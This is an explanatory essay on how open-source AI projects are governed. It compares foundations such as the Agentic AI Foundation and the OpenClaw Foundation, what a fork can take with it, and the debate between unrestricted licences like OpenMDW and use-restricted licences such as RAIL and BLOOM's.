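# Governing Open-Source AI Projects: Foundations, Alignment Policies, Forks and National Law

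## What foundations, licences and forks control

In an open-source AI project, people jointly build an AI model, or software that works with AI models, and publish it for anyone to copy, run and change. Many projects begin with one company or one programmer and later move to a foundation, a non-profit legal entity that holds the project's name, accounts and money and signs contracts on its behalf. A foundation has a home state, the country under whose law it exists, and must obey that country's courts and government even when most of the project's contributors live elsewhere.

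Conflict in an open-source AI project can start when members want new rules or when a government restricts the work. The rules might include an alignment policy, which covers how the project trains its model and how the model should behave, or a usage policy, which limits what others may do with the model after release. Contributors who object can fork the project, which means copying it and continuing separately under different control. What members, governments and objecting contributors can achieve depends on who controls each part of the project, and an AI model has more parts than ordinary software.

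### The parts of a project

Source code is the text of the programs that prepare the data, train the model and run it. Often no single party owns it. For example, under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, contributors keep the copyright in what they write. They license it under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it.

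Training produces a model's weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. At two bytes per number, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model fill a 16-gigabyte file, small enough to fit on a phone. The organisation that trained the model controls the file until publishing it. After that, everyone who has downloaded the file has a working copy.

The training data are much larger, and the project seldom owns them. Authors, publishers and websites hold the rights to most of the text that language models learn from. The project controls only its selection and filtering of the data and the cleaned copy on its own disks.

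A project's name is a legal asset separate from its code. A trademark owner can stop others from offering similar goods under a confusingly similar name, whatever the code's licence allows. OpenClaw is a popular program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on the user's own computer. The newsletter catalaize reports in *OpenClaw* that the project gave up an earlier name under legal pressure from Anthropic, which thought it resembled the name of its Claude models. The project kept its code and continued to grow under the new name.

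The administrators of a project's code repository, weights download page and web domain decide what visitors find there, though the companies that run these services can close the accounts. In MCP, two "lead maintainers" administer all the project's infrastructure. Training also requires thousands of specialised chips, which most projects have to rent, and a legal person has to sign the rental contract and pay the bill.

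Maintainers, the people who accept or reject proposed changes, often do this work as part of a job elsewhere. The chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Red Hat and the Chinese technology group Tencent all contribute to OpenClaw, and Red Hat and Tencent also supply maintainers. An employer can reassign maintainers, and a government can forbid some of them to work together, without changing any code.

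### Degrees of openness

For ordinary software, "open source" usually means that the source code is public and the licence lets anyone use it for any purpose, study it, change it and pass it on. The term fits AI badly because people also need a model's weights to run it and its training data to rebuild it.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, whether or not the data and training code are public. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code and training data, or with enough detail to rebuild the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, adopted a definition for AI in 2024 that is close to fully open. It requires the code, the weights and detailed information about the data, but lets a project withhold data it has no right to share. An open-weight model can still come with a behavioural-use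 licence, which forbids listed harmful purposes and requires users to pass on the same restrictions.

*Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, rejects the division of AI systems into open and closed. It splits a system into eight components: compute, data, source code, weights, system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), operational control and records, the applications built on top, and the people. Each component has its own degree of openness, and different parties with competing interests control them. The paper criticises the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan for equating "open source" with "open weight", and finds a similar oversimplification in the European Union's AI Act. It argues that such simplifications make openness look like an all-or-nothing choice, which makes an outright ban a more realistic option than it ever was for ordinary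 open-source software.

That point also applies to governance. A project can release its weights publicly while a single organisation keeps control of its data, name and computing budget. Which organisation has that control, and who runs it, varies a good deal, as two recent foundations show.

### A fund inside a larger foundation

The Linux Foundation, a US non-profit that hosts the Linux operating system and many other projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its first three projects: MCP, contributed by Anthropic; the agent software goose, contributed by Block; and AGENTS.md, a format for giving project-specific instructions to coding agents, contributed by OpenAI. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* describes the AAIF as "a directed fund under the Linux Foundation",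 which means that it has a budget and a governing board but, despite its name, is not a separate legal entity.

Members of the Agentic AI Foundation get more representation on its governing board if they pay for a higher tier. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and is limited to eight members, each with a guaranteed seat. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight places at the launch. Gold members pay $200,000 each and elect one representative between them. Silver members pay by headcount, from $5,000 to $75,000 if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Universities and other non-profits can join free as associates, without a vote. At list prices, the 18 Gold members at launch owed a total of $3.6 million for one shared seat, while the Platinum members owed $2.8 million for eight.

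Membership has since grown quickly, to 146 organisations by February 2026 (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*) and later to 188, but the balance of seats has not changed with it. David Nalley, who chairs the board, works for Amazon Web Services, the treasurer works for Google, and the Gold representative works for Shopify. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page lists no board member from Block. The Technical Committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, also has one representative from each Platinum member.

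The board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) decides on budgets, recruitment and the admission of projects, while the projects keep "full autonomy over their technical direction", according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). In MCP, a small group of maintainers sets that direction. The two lead maintainers can veto any decision. Only they can propose changes to the governance rules, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve any change. Maintainer seats go to individuals, and none is reserved for a company. However, one lead maintainer works for Anthropic, and one core maintainer works for OpenAI and also represents it on the AAIF's board.

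The companies that fund a foundation could not impose an alignment policy on one of its projects by vote. They could withhold money from the project and reject new projects that lacked such a policy. To change the existing project directly, they would need its maintainers to adopt the policy.

The host ranks above both the board and the maintainers. One example is the x402 Foundation, another directed fund hosted by the Linux Foundation, which supports a payment standard. *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* gives each board representative one vote, but the Linux Foundation has "custody of and final authority over" the money. The board can amend the charter by a two-thirds vote only if the Linux Foundation approves. Trademarks must go to the Linux Foundation or its subsidiary LF Projects, LLC. The Linux Foundation has no obligation to act on the fund's behalf unless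 money raised by the fund covers the full cost, so even with a large institution behind it, a directed fund on these terms would have to find the money for its own lawsuit.

A court hearing a claim about the AAIF's money or contracts would therefore address the Linux Foundation. A claim about MCP would more likely go to LF Projects, which the LF Projects policies describe as a Delaware series limited liability company. Such a company contains separate compartments, called series, and under Delaware law each can hold assets, make contracts and be sued in its own name. MCP is one of these series, and LF Projects must approve any change to its governance rules. The Linux Foundation, LF Projects and the MCP series are all American legal persons, so a US sanctions order would bind them wherever MCP's maintainers live.

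### A separate charity

The OpenClaw Foundation took the other course. Peter Steinberger wrote OpenClaw as a weekend project in Austria, joined OpenAI in February 2026, and in July presented a new foundation to look after the software. OpenClaw's announcement describes a 501(c)(3) organisation, a type of US non-profit that may receive tax-deductible gifts and may not distribute its surplus to private persons. The foundation has its own staff, ten of whom were named at the launch, and promises to keep the software under the MIT licence, a short permissive licence.

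The OpenClaw Foundation is funded by donors, and a donation to a charity does not by itself give the donor a vote. The University of Michigan is the largest donor. Other donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company. Red Hat became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation*). Other companies provide services in kind, including hosting and testing capacity.

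It is harder to tell who votes. Directors have the final legal say in a US non-profit corporation, but the announcement does not name a board, reproduce any bylaws or give the state of incorporation. It does state who has day-to-day authority: "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." He does so as an employee of OpenAI, where he leads Claw Labs, a team that works on shared product improvements. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project open and independent, but the announcement gives no terms for that commitment, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could enforce it.

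The OpenClaw Foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", a neutral ground where every laboratory can connect its models. This would make it neutral between companies, but it is still a US organisation, like the Linux Foundation. RISC-V International, which looks after an open standard for chip design, moved its seat to Switzerland. A US court or agency would address the OpenClaw Foundation directly. It could also affect the project through OpenAI, since an order limiting what OpenAI's staff may work on would bind the person who makes the project's technical decisions.

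Neither structure is clearly safer. The AAIF spreads influence over eight large companies and leaves legal control with a host that has many other projects to protect and may prefer a quiet settlement to a fight over one of them. The OpenClaw Foundation has only one project to defend, but it depends heavily on Steinberger and, through him, on one company. If he fell out with the directors, they would control the payroll, but many contributors would probably be loyal to him. The dispute would begin over who keeps the OpenClaw name and repository, which the announcement does not settle.

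### A hypothetical project

MCP and OpenClaw are software that connects to models other organisations train. Most hard questions about alignment and usage policies arise when a project has its own model, so a simple invented case is useful here.

Suppose a Delaware non-profit hosts an open language model. It resembles the Rust Foundation, a Delaware membership corporation whose bylaws charge it with managing the Rust programming language's trademark and technical infrastructure. The non-profit owns its project's name, signs the contract for computing power, and holds the account on a US hosting site from which the public downloads the weights. Contributors in several countries write the code and prepare the data. The model has 8 billion parameters, and the project trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

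The number of arithmetic operations in such a training run, its training compute, follows from a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, so four more. For the hypothetical model this gives

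6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP,

where FLOP stands for floating-point operations. The rule leaves out some smaller terms and any failed or experimental runs, but it is good enough to place a model above or below a legal threshold, and several laws use training compute for just that purpose.

If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a fairly optimistic figure for the Nvidia H100, the training run takes 500,000 chip-hours, or about three weeks on 1,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs $1 million, excluding wages, data preparation and mistakes. A well-funded non-profit could afford that, but most volunteer groups could not.

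### What a fork can take with it

Suppose some contributors reject a decision by the non-profit or the US government and want to continue the project on their own.

| Part | Who controls it in the hypothetical project | What a fork gets |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contributors own the copyright and license it to all | A full copy, on the licence's terms |
| Weights | The non-profit before release, every holder of a copy afterwards | The released versions, on the licence's terms |
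| Training data | Outside rights holders; the non-profit holds the cleaned copy | Whatever the project has published |
| Trademark | The non-profit | Nothing; it needs a new name |
| Repository, domain and download page | The non-profit's administrators and the hosting companies | Nothing; it opens new accounts |
| Money and compute contracts | The non-profit | Nothing; it needs a new legal person to sign |
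| People | They themselves, and their employers | Those who choose to come and lawfully can |

The Apache licence grants its copyright permissions irrevocably to anyone who follows its terms, so the non-profit can stop publishing new versions but cannot withdraw old ones from people who have them. The licence expressly withholds permission to use the project's trademarks. A fork of MCP, for example, could immediately use the full specification, but it could not call itself MCP. It would also lose the support that comes with AAIF membership, which includes paid GitHub and Cloudflare services, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*.

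How useful a fork of a model is depends on how open the release was. With the weights alone, developers can run the model and retrain it lightly. By the same rule of thumb, further training on a billion tokens takes about 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original run, or some 33 chip-hours. That is often enough to change how a model behaves. To build the next model from scratch, developers also need the training data, another $1 million or so of computing power, and a supplier willing to sell it. A fully open release provides the data, but developers still have to obtain the computing power.

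If the fork opens a new account on the same US hosting site and puts its weights there, it is as exposed to a US order to that site as the original was.

### Four positions

People who agree on these facts still disagree about what the hypothetical project should do. Supporters of unrestricted use want it to publish its work for any purpose and leave misuse to the laws that already bind users. Supporters of project rules want it to adopt an alignment policy and a usage policy, and perhaps to write the usage policy into the licence. Others think public regulation should set the limits on powerful models, because a private board has neither the mandate nor the means to do so. Supporters of the freedom to leave think it matters most that contributors should be able to fork the project, or move the foundation to another country, when its board or home state goes too far.

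Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on questions that can be answered. Will a court enforce a usage policy against someone who downloaded the weights and never signed anything? Does an alignment policy have any effect if strangers can retrain the model for the price of a dinner? How far does American law apply to a project whose contributors live abroad, and how far do European and Chinese law apply to a Delaware non-profit? If the foundation moves, which of its obligations remain in the country it left? Can a fork that has the weights, but not the name, money or chips, keep an AI project going for long?

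## The case for unrestricted use

The Free Software Foundation, the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation all hold that a licence should let anyone use the work for any purpose, although the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their software, disagrees with the other two on many other issues. On this view, the hypothetical Delaware non-profit may still adopt an alignment policy and train its model to refuse whatever its members think it should refuse, but it may not call the model open source if it writes a usage policy into the licence.

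### The rule in three definitions

The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software lists four freedoms, numbered from zero. The first, Freedom 0, is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose.

The Open Source Definition turns the same idea into tests for licences. It grew out of guidelines written for Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system. It has ten criteria, as Robertson (2026) explains in *How do open source licenses work, and what do they leave out?* The Open Source Initiative reviews a licence before adding it to the approved list. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, so a licence that excluded armed forces would fail. Clause 6 forbids restrictions on use in a specific "field of endeavor", and gives business and genetic research as examples, so a licence that excluded weapons design would also fail.

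The Initiative's notes on clause 5 deal with export controls, which matter for any foundation based in a particular country. A licence may remind users of these laws and their duty to obey them, but it may not incorporate the restrictions itself. The licence therefore imposes no export restriction of its own if the law changes or does not apply to a particular user.

The Open Source AI Definition of 2024 applies these rules to models. In *Open Source AI Salons and What's Next* (2026), the Open Source Initiative lists the definition's four freedoms as use, study, modification and sharing. Under the definition, people may use the system for any purpose without asking permission and modify it for any purpose, "including to change its output". A project can therefore train a model to refuse certain requests and still meet the definition, but its licence cannot forbid users to remove those refusals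 through further training.

Many publishers do not go this far. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* cites Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, who surveyed 68 models in May 2026. Of the 40 that were not closed, none met the Open Source AI Definition. Half were open-weight models, and the other half were in a lower category, "weights available", for models whose weights can be downloaded but whose licences may restrict use.

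### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford published code for JSON, a simple text format for exchanging data. He added one sentence to the permissive MIT licence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Crockford later explained that he was thinking of the US government's talk of "evildoers" after the attacks of September 2001. JSON became the standard data format for web services, and many other programs included his code, along with its licence.

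Debian's reviewers read the sentence literally, as a restriction on what people could use the software for, so the code could not go into Debian's main distribution. This affected PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, because its JSON module contained some of Crockford's code. Around 2013 Debian switched to a replacement module, and PHP adopted a new one in version 7.

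The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, had accepted the JSON licence for years. In November 2016 it moved the licence to its list of forbidden licences and gave projects that already shipped code under it until the end of April 2017 to remove that code. The Free Software Foundation also classes the licence as non-free. It concedes that the requirement to use the software "for Good, not Evil" may be unenforceable, but says that users cannot assume this.

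Crockford is not known to have sued anyone over the clause, and it is hard to name a wrongdoer it stopped. Meanwhile, volunteers on several large projects spent time finding, debating and rewriting working code. Supporters of unrestricted use draw four arguments from cases like this.

### The arguments

Vague terms deter lawful users, because a company's lawyer cannot certify that none of its customers will ever use a product for evil. Crockford said in a talk that IBM had asked him for an exemption for this reason, and that he gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use his software for evil. Most companies would have chosen other software instead. Such a clause also destroys what Linux Magazine's column *The Linux Voice View* calls "permission in advance", which lets developers build on approved code without each hiring a lawyer to read the licence. Richard Fontana,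 a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that the use restrictions in today's AI model licences "may be well intended in some cases but are difficult to interpret".

Better drafting can answer part of this argument. The Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), for instance, replace "evil" with a list of forbidden uses. But a list precise enough for a lawyer to apply will miss harms its drafters did not foresee, and broadening it to cover them makes it vague again.

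Precise drafting does not make different usage policies easier to combine. Someone who builds a product from five components under five different policies has to comply with all of them, and so does every customer. Some combinations are unlawful to distribute. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers the Linux kernel, forbids distributors from adding further restrictions, so nobody can lawfully distribute a program that merges GPL-covered code with code under the JSON licence. The same problem arises when developers merge models or train one on another's output. White (2025), in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*, complains of a "proliferation of bespoke, incompatible licenses" for models. This argument would be much weaker if every project adopted the same list of restrictions, but projects would first have to agree on what belongs on it.

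A usage policy also requires the licensor to decide which uses are moral. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, wrote in 1999 that software has to be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organisation. Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, compares a restricted program to a pen sold with conditions on what its owner may write. A foundation's board would have to rule on moral disputes for users in every country, though users did not elect it and a few companies may fund it. Keeping the right to cut users off would also let a government or a large donor press the foundation to use it against an unpopular group.

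Finally, supporters of unrestricted use hold that misuse is a matter for public law, because legislators answer to voters and courts hear both sides. Laws against fraud, for example, still apply when the fraud is committed with free software. Perens wrote that political arguments "belong on the floor of Congress, not in software licenses". Stallman, who opposes torture, argues that a licence could not stop it, because licences depend on the state for enforcement and a state that tortures people will ignore them. The case for relying on public law is weakest where no law covers the misuse or the law is years behind the technology. Supporters accept this weakness because they trust a slow legislature more than thousands of licensors setting their own rules.

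### OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation has put this position into a licence written for models, OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights). It released the licence in May 2025 and version 1.1 a year later. The foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) objects to model licences that exclude groups of users or kinds of use, and argues that ordinary software licences fit models badly. Michael Dolan, who leads the foundation's legal work, gave TechTarget the main reason for the poor fit. A file of weights is "basically data", he said, and contains no copyrightable work. If that is right, a licence that grants only copyright permissions may leave the recipient unsure what other permissions they need.

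OpenMDW therefore grants rights under copyright, patent, database and trade secret law together. Recipients may "deal in the Model Materials without restriction". These materials are the model and any data, code and documentation the publisher supplies under the licence. Anyone who redistributes them must keep the licence text and the existing notices. The licence forbids no uses, does not require users to publish modified versions and sets no conditions on what the model generates. White also intended it to match the "free and open-source" wording in the EU's AI Act, which exempts some open models from some duties.

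OpenMDW does not require the publisher to release any particular component. A company can release a model's weights under the license and withhold the training data and code, though such a release would not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft helped to write OpenMDW. Its largest adopter is Nvidia, which used to write its own licence terms. Nvidia plans to use version 1.1 for future releases in four model families, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), a census on the licence's website, counted 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers by the end of August. Nvidia accounted for 30 of those groups. The start-ups Arcee AI and Poolside have also adopted OpenMDW, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has adopted it for one model family. Although Meta helped to write OpenMDW,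 its own Llama licence still limits commercial use above a certain number of users.

### Doubts on the licence list

Brian Behlendorf, a founder of the Apache project, asked whether the new OpenMDW licence was needed. In *OpenMDW license* (2025), he suggested that a guide to using existing permissive licences for models might have been enough, though he saw no conflict between OpenMDW and the Open Source Definition. Fontana similarly told TechTarget that he saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to the Apache licence.

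The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 of the licence for approval on 13 August 2026. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) affirmed that it complies with clauses 5 and 6. The reviewers who replied in the same thread focused on a different provision, under which anyone who sues claiming that the model materials infringe a patent or copyright loses all rights under the licence, unless someone else sued them first. Several approved licences have such a clause for patents, but version 1.1 added copyright.

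Fontana (2026) described how this could affect a programmer who finds that a company trained a model on her open-source code. If she sues because she thinks the model infringes her copyright, she loses her licence to the model and to any other code released with it. Simon Phipps (2026) thought the problem was fundamental, because a licence that revokes Freedom 0 over a copyright claim "cannot assure software freedom".

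In reply, Dolan argued that nobody should be able to rely on a licence while asking a court to declare the licensed material unlawful. The realistic threat to a model's publisher is a copyright suit, which a clause limited to patents would not cover. The programmer could still win damages or an injunction, and a suit about the model's output alone would not trigger the clause. Dolan later found a precedent in an approved licence from the library organisation OCLC. That licence ends when a user sues a contributor for any "intellectual property infringement".

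The clause is hard to fit under clause 6 because it depends on what users do in court, not on what they use the model for. It still gives some users a reason to stay away, which is the objection supporters of unrestricted use make to usage policies. Moming Duan (2026), who has written model licences himself, said that as a developer he would avoid models released under OpenMDW, though he did not claim that it fails the definition.

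Pamela Chestek (2026), a licensing lawyer, raised a separate concern about a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. Nobody can clear the rights in training data they have never seen. If a court read the paragraph as a duty, a publisher could end almost anyone's licence for breaching it. Dolan answered that the paragraph only allocates risk and is not grounds for ending a licence, and pointed to similar wording in the Apache licence. His reading is more natural, but the Apache wording is milder, and redrafting the paragraph would settle the question more reliably than an email from the drafters.

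The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* lists 102 messages between 13 and 31 August, most of them about OpenMDW, and list members were still arguing on the last day. The hypothetical non-profit need not wait for the outcome, because the Apache licence is already approved, forbids no uses, and ends only the patent licence of a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent.

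### Weights that nobody can recall

The arguments above come mostly from the 1990s, and critics say they no longer fit AI models. When a maintainer fixes a dangerous flaw in ordinary software, most users want the corrected version and install it, but a person who wants a model's dangerous abilities will keep the old copy. A capable model also has a wider range of uses than an ordinary program. It can help an unskilled person with fraud, break-ins or perhaps weapons, including in ways its developers never thought to test. Authorities usually enforce public law after the damage is done, and only against people they can find. A foundation that publishes weights for any purpose therefore takes a risk on behalf of everyone else, and cannot recall the weights later.

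Supporters of unrestricted use reply that a usage policy does not let a foundation recall published weights either, and that someone prepared to break the criminal law is unlikely to obey a licence. If a model is too dangerous for criminals to have, they argue, the foundation should withhold it. The foundation can test a model before release, and the Open Source Definition does not oblige it to publish anything.

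Supporters of unrestricted use also ask how much a release adds to what a malicious person could already do with search engines, commercial services and earlier open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in 2024. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. That judgement applied to the models of 2024 and has to be made again for each more capable generation. Comparing each release only with the models already available can also miss cumulative risk, because each release may add only a little danger while all of them together add a lot.

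The reply about criminals is convincing, but some harmful use is legal. A company might lawfully use a model to watch its workers or to reject job applicants on dubious grounds, and companies have lawyers who read licences. IBM's lawyers took even a joke about evil seriously. That is the best evidence that usage clauses deter lawful users, but it is also evidence that a clear clause could deter some harmful ones. Perens would answer that people who want to stop a lawful practice should persuade a legislature to ban it for everyone, whatever software they use.

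## The case for project rules on training and use

Perens's advice depends on legislators knowing what to ban. People who want a project to bind itself and its users reply that the developers usually know first, because they have watched the model fail in testing. Developers can also set limits on the day they release the model, whereas a statute may take years. On this view, the hypothetical Delaware non-profit should adopt an alignment policy and a usage policy, and put at least part of the usage policy where strangers must take notice of it.

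### Why developers should set limits

The RAIL Initiative, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, promotes behavioural-use licences for AI. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) sets out the group's argument and includes sample clauses. One covers a weather model trained on data from the north-eastern United States, and forbids its use in other regions, where it forecasts badly. Another bars people from using an image-captioning model to describe scenes to blind users, because the model always names an object, even one of a kind that was not in its training data. A parliament is unlikely to legislate for a single weather model, but its developers can easily add a clause to its licence.

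Supporters of unrestricted use would withhold a model too dangerous for criminals to have. Most models are not that dangerous, and withholding them would deprive researchers and small companies of something useful. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that teams without lawyers often feel they must release a model without restrictions or keep it to themselves. A ready-made behavioural-use licence gives them a third option. Contractor and colleagues expect companies to police themselves, since their lawyers check licence terms before engineers may use the software. IBM's response to the joke about evil supports this expectation.

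Supporters of the Ethical Source movement argue that people who give their code away may refuse, as a matter of conscience, to take part in abuses, including lawful ones. In September 2019 the programmer Seth Vargo learned that Chef, a company whose customers relied on some of his code, had a contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and he deleted the code in protest. Chef restored it from a copy, as the licence allowed, but after several days of criticism announced it would not renew the contract. The same month Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. She later founded the Organization for Ethical Source.

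Using the Universal Declaration also partly answers the complaint that licensors impose their private morality, because most governments profess to accept the Declaration. But its drafters wrote it for states, in broad terms that a company's lawyer would struggle to apply. Version 3 of the Hippocratic License also offers optional modules on subjects such as fossil fuels and military activity, on which governments agree much less.

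Licences with use restrictions, known as RAIL licences, spread quickly at first. McDuff and colleagues studied repositories with a stated licence on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found that the share under RAIL licences rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. RAIL licences then ranked second to the Apache licence by number of repositories and fourth by downloads. In January 2024 there were about five RAIL repositories for every eight under Apache. By June 2025 there were about two for every eight, although the number of RAIL repositories had nearly doubled to 77,000.

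The restrictions overlap more than complaints about incompatible licences suggest. McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 kinds and found that almost all the licences had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaches of the law. They propose a standard list of restrictions, with optional additions for fields such as medicine.

Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that an independent developer with no money is in a weak position against a large corporation, and that a licence nobody enforces may only make its author look responsible. They suggest that volunteers publish a list of violations and that lawyers working for free bring joint cases against repeat offenders.

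### Where a project can put a rule

A project can set rules in seven places, and the licence is only one of them. Charters, training-data policies, behaviour standards and release tests govern the project's own conduct, while licences, trademark terms and hosting terms govern people outside the project.

| Place | Who adopts it | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Founders or members | Members of the project | Members object, or exclude the offender |
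| Training-data policy | The board or the data team | The people who collect and filter data | The project removes the data and may have to retrain |
| Model-behaviour standard | The board or the training team | The people who train and assess the model | The project retrains the model |
| Release test | The board or the maintainers | Whoever can publish the weights | The project delays or cancels the release |
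| Licence | The holders of rights in the model | People who receive the model under it | The licensor ends the licence or sues |
| Trademark terms | The trademark's owner | Anyone who offers a product under the name | The product needs a new name |
| Hosting terms | The company or foundation that runs the site or service | Account holders, including the project itself | The host removes files or closes the account |

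Rules on the project's own conduct are easier to defend. The people they bind chose to join and can leave, and none of these rules conflicts with the Open Source Definition. The project can also apply them while it still holds the only copy of the weights, but after publication anyone can retrain the model on data the project rejected.

Trademark terms can apply to people outside the project without limiting what they do with the model. The Open Source Definition lets a licence require modified versions to take a different name, so the hypothetical non-profit could reserve its name for versions that pass its release test. Mozilla used its trademark this way with its Firefox browser. It would not let Debian use the Firefox name for a modified version unless Mozilla approved the changes, and from 2006 Debian shipped the browser as Iceweasel for about ten years. A modified model under another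 name could still do everything the non-profit dislikes, but its publisher could not use the non-profit's name to gain users' trust.

Hosting terms work best when the model runs on the host's own computers. The host can then cut off an abusive customer the same day, which Contractor and colleagues consider easier than going to court. A site that only distributes weights can only refuse further downloads. The non-profit is also a customer of its hosting site, so the site's rules may matter more to the non-profit than its own rules do.

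### BLOOM: rules for members and for strangers

BigScience, a research collaboration, trained the language model BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. *BLOOM* (2024) describes the model, which has 176 billion parameters and was built by hundreds of researchers. BigScience put rules in both a charter and a licence.

The charter names five main values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. It applies to BigScience's members. Other people's uses of the model are covered by the licence and the model card, which describes the model's intended uses and limits. The charter's values are too general to show when a member has broken them. They served mainly to guide working groups as they wrote more specific documents, including the licence.

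The drafters of the licence first considered banning commercial use. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Talat and colleagues, 2022) explains that they found "commercial" hard to define and often a poor guide to harm. For example, a company's translation tool may be harmless, while a police force that profiles suspects can do harm without making a profit. The drafters therefore listed harmful uses instead, drawing on the model card, participants' opinions, scientific evidence and the EU's draft AI Act.

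The final licence, published by BigScience (2022), has 13 prohibitions. Users may not:

- break any applicable law, or exploit or harm minors
- spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or personal information that could harm someone
- defame, harass or impersonate people
- publish generated text without stating that a machine wrote it
- make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create binding obligations
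- discriminate against people for legally protected characteristics, or discriminate against or harm them for their social behaviour or predicted personality
- exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental condition, to distort its members' behaviour harmfully
- give medical advice or interpret medical results
- generate information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum procedures.

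Several of these uses are already illegal in many countries, so the licence adds little against them. The bans on medical and police use go much further because they also cover lawful uses. A hospital that lawfully tested BLOOM as an aid to reading laboratory results would breach the licence, even if a doctor checked every answer. Such clauses best show that usage policies do more than repeat the criminal law, but they are also the most likely to stop something useful. The ban on breaking any applicable law makes a legal offence a breach of the licence as well, which the Open Source Initiative rejects in its notes on export controls.

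Paragraphs 4 and 5 require those who distribute the model to pass on the use restrictions. Suppose a software company downloads BLOOM, retrains it to answer customers' questions and sells the result to a bank. The company must give the bank a copy of the licence and include the use restrictions in their contract as an enforceable term. The bank must require its own users to comply. Offering the model over the internet counts as distribution, so the company could not avoid the clause by keeping the weights on its own servers. A new model trained on BLOOM's output to perform similarly also counts as a derivative. The restrictions do not extend to the source code that accompanies the model.

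Paragraph 7 requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version and reserves BigScience's right to restrict misuse remotely. But BigScience has no practical way to do so when someone runs the weights on their own computer.

A researcher whose work was lawful soon found a problem with the list. BigScience had invited comments on a Hugging Face page opened by yjernite, *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, and he replied that the rule on labelling machine-written text threatened his entire field. He studies ways to hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, which could help people evade censorship, and a label would give the message away. BigScience thanked him and promised to discuss it.

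### The Open Model Initiative: a rule about data

The Open Model Initiative planned to control what its model learned without restricting how people used it. Invoke, Civitai and Comfy Org, three companies that work with image-generating AI, started the initiative in 2024. Keirsey, comfyanonymous and colleagues signed the founding announcement, as did the founder of LAION, a non-profit that publishes training datasets. LAION withdrew from formal participation after the initiative's supporters complained.

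The Open Model Initiative said it would generally exclude all depictions of children from its training data to prevent the model from producing sexual images of children. The initiative did not intend to block adult content, and a model that has learned to draw both adults in sexual scenes and children may be able to combine them. A model trained without images of children would lack part of what it needs to do this, but it would also draw schools and families badly. The initiative also planned to leave out the ability to imitate artists by name, or to depict real people, without their consent.

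The licence would probably be MIT or Apache, so users could add anything the initiative had left out. Its founders accepted this and said that people who retrained the model would make their own moral decisions and take responsibility for them. The exclusion would still have had some value, because someone who wanted the missing ability would have to collect images and train the model on them. With images of child abuse, that work would itself usually be a crime.

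When the Linux Foundation (2024) took in the project that August, it promised a community-led steering committee, a transparent dataset and an alpha version of the model by the end of the year. The initiative then moved to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella for AI projects. In its welcome, LF AI & Data required an approved open-source licence and listed "ethical" criteria covering artists and other individuals, but did not repeat the rule about children.

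The Open Model Initiative went on to publish tools, including its *Data Pipeline*, which offers code for preparing datasets and training image generators. By April 2026 the project had entered a second phase. Zhipeng Huang, who chairs its technical committee, describes this phase as a shared contest to train image models faster, along with published training recipes and standard evaluations. His account of the first phase lists working groups and priorities but does not mention an alpha model.

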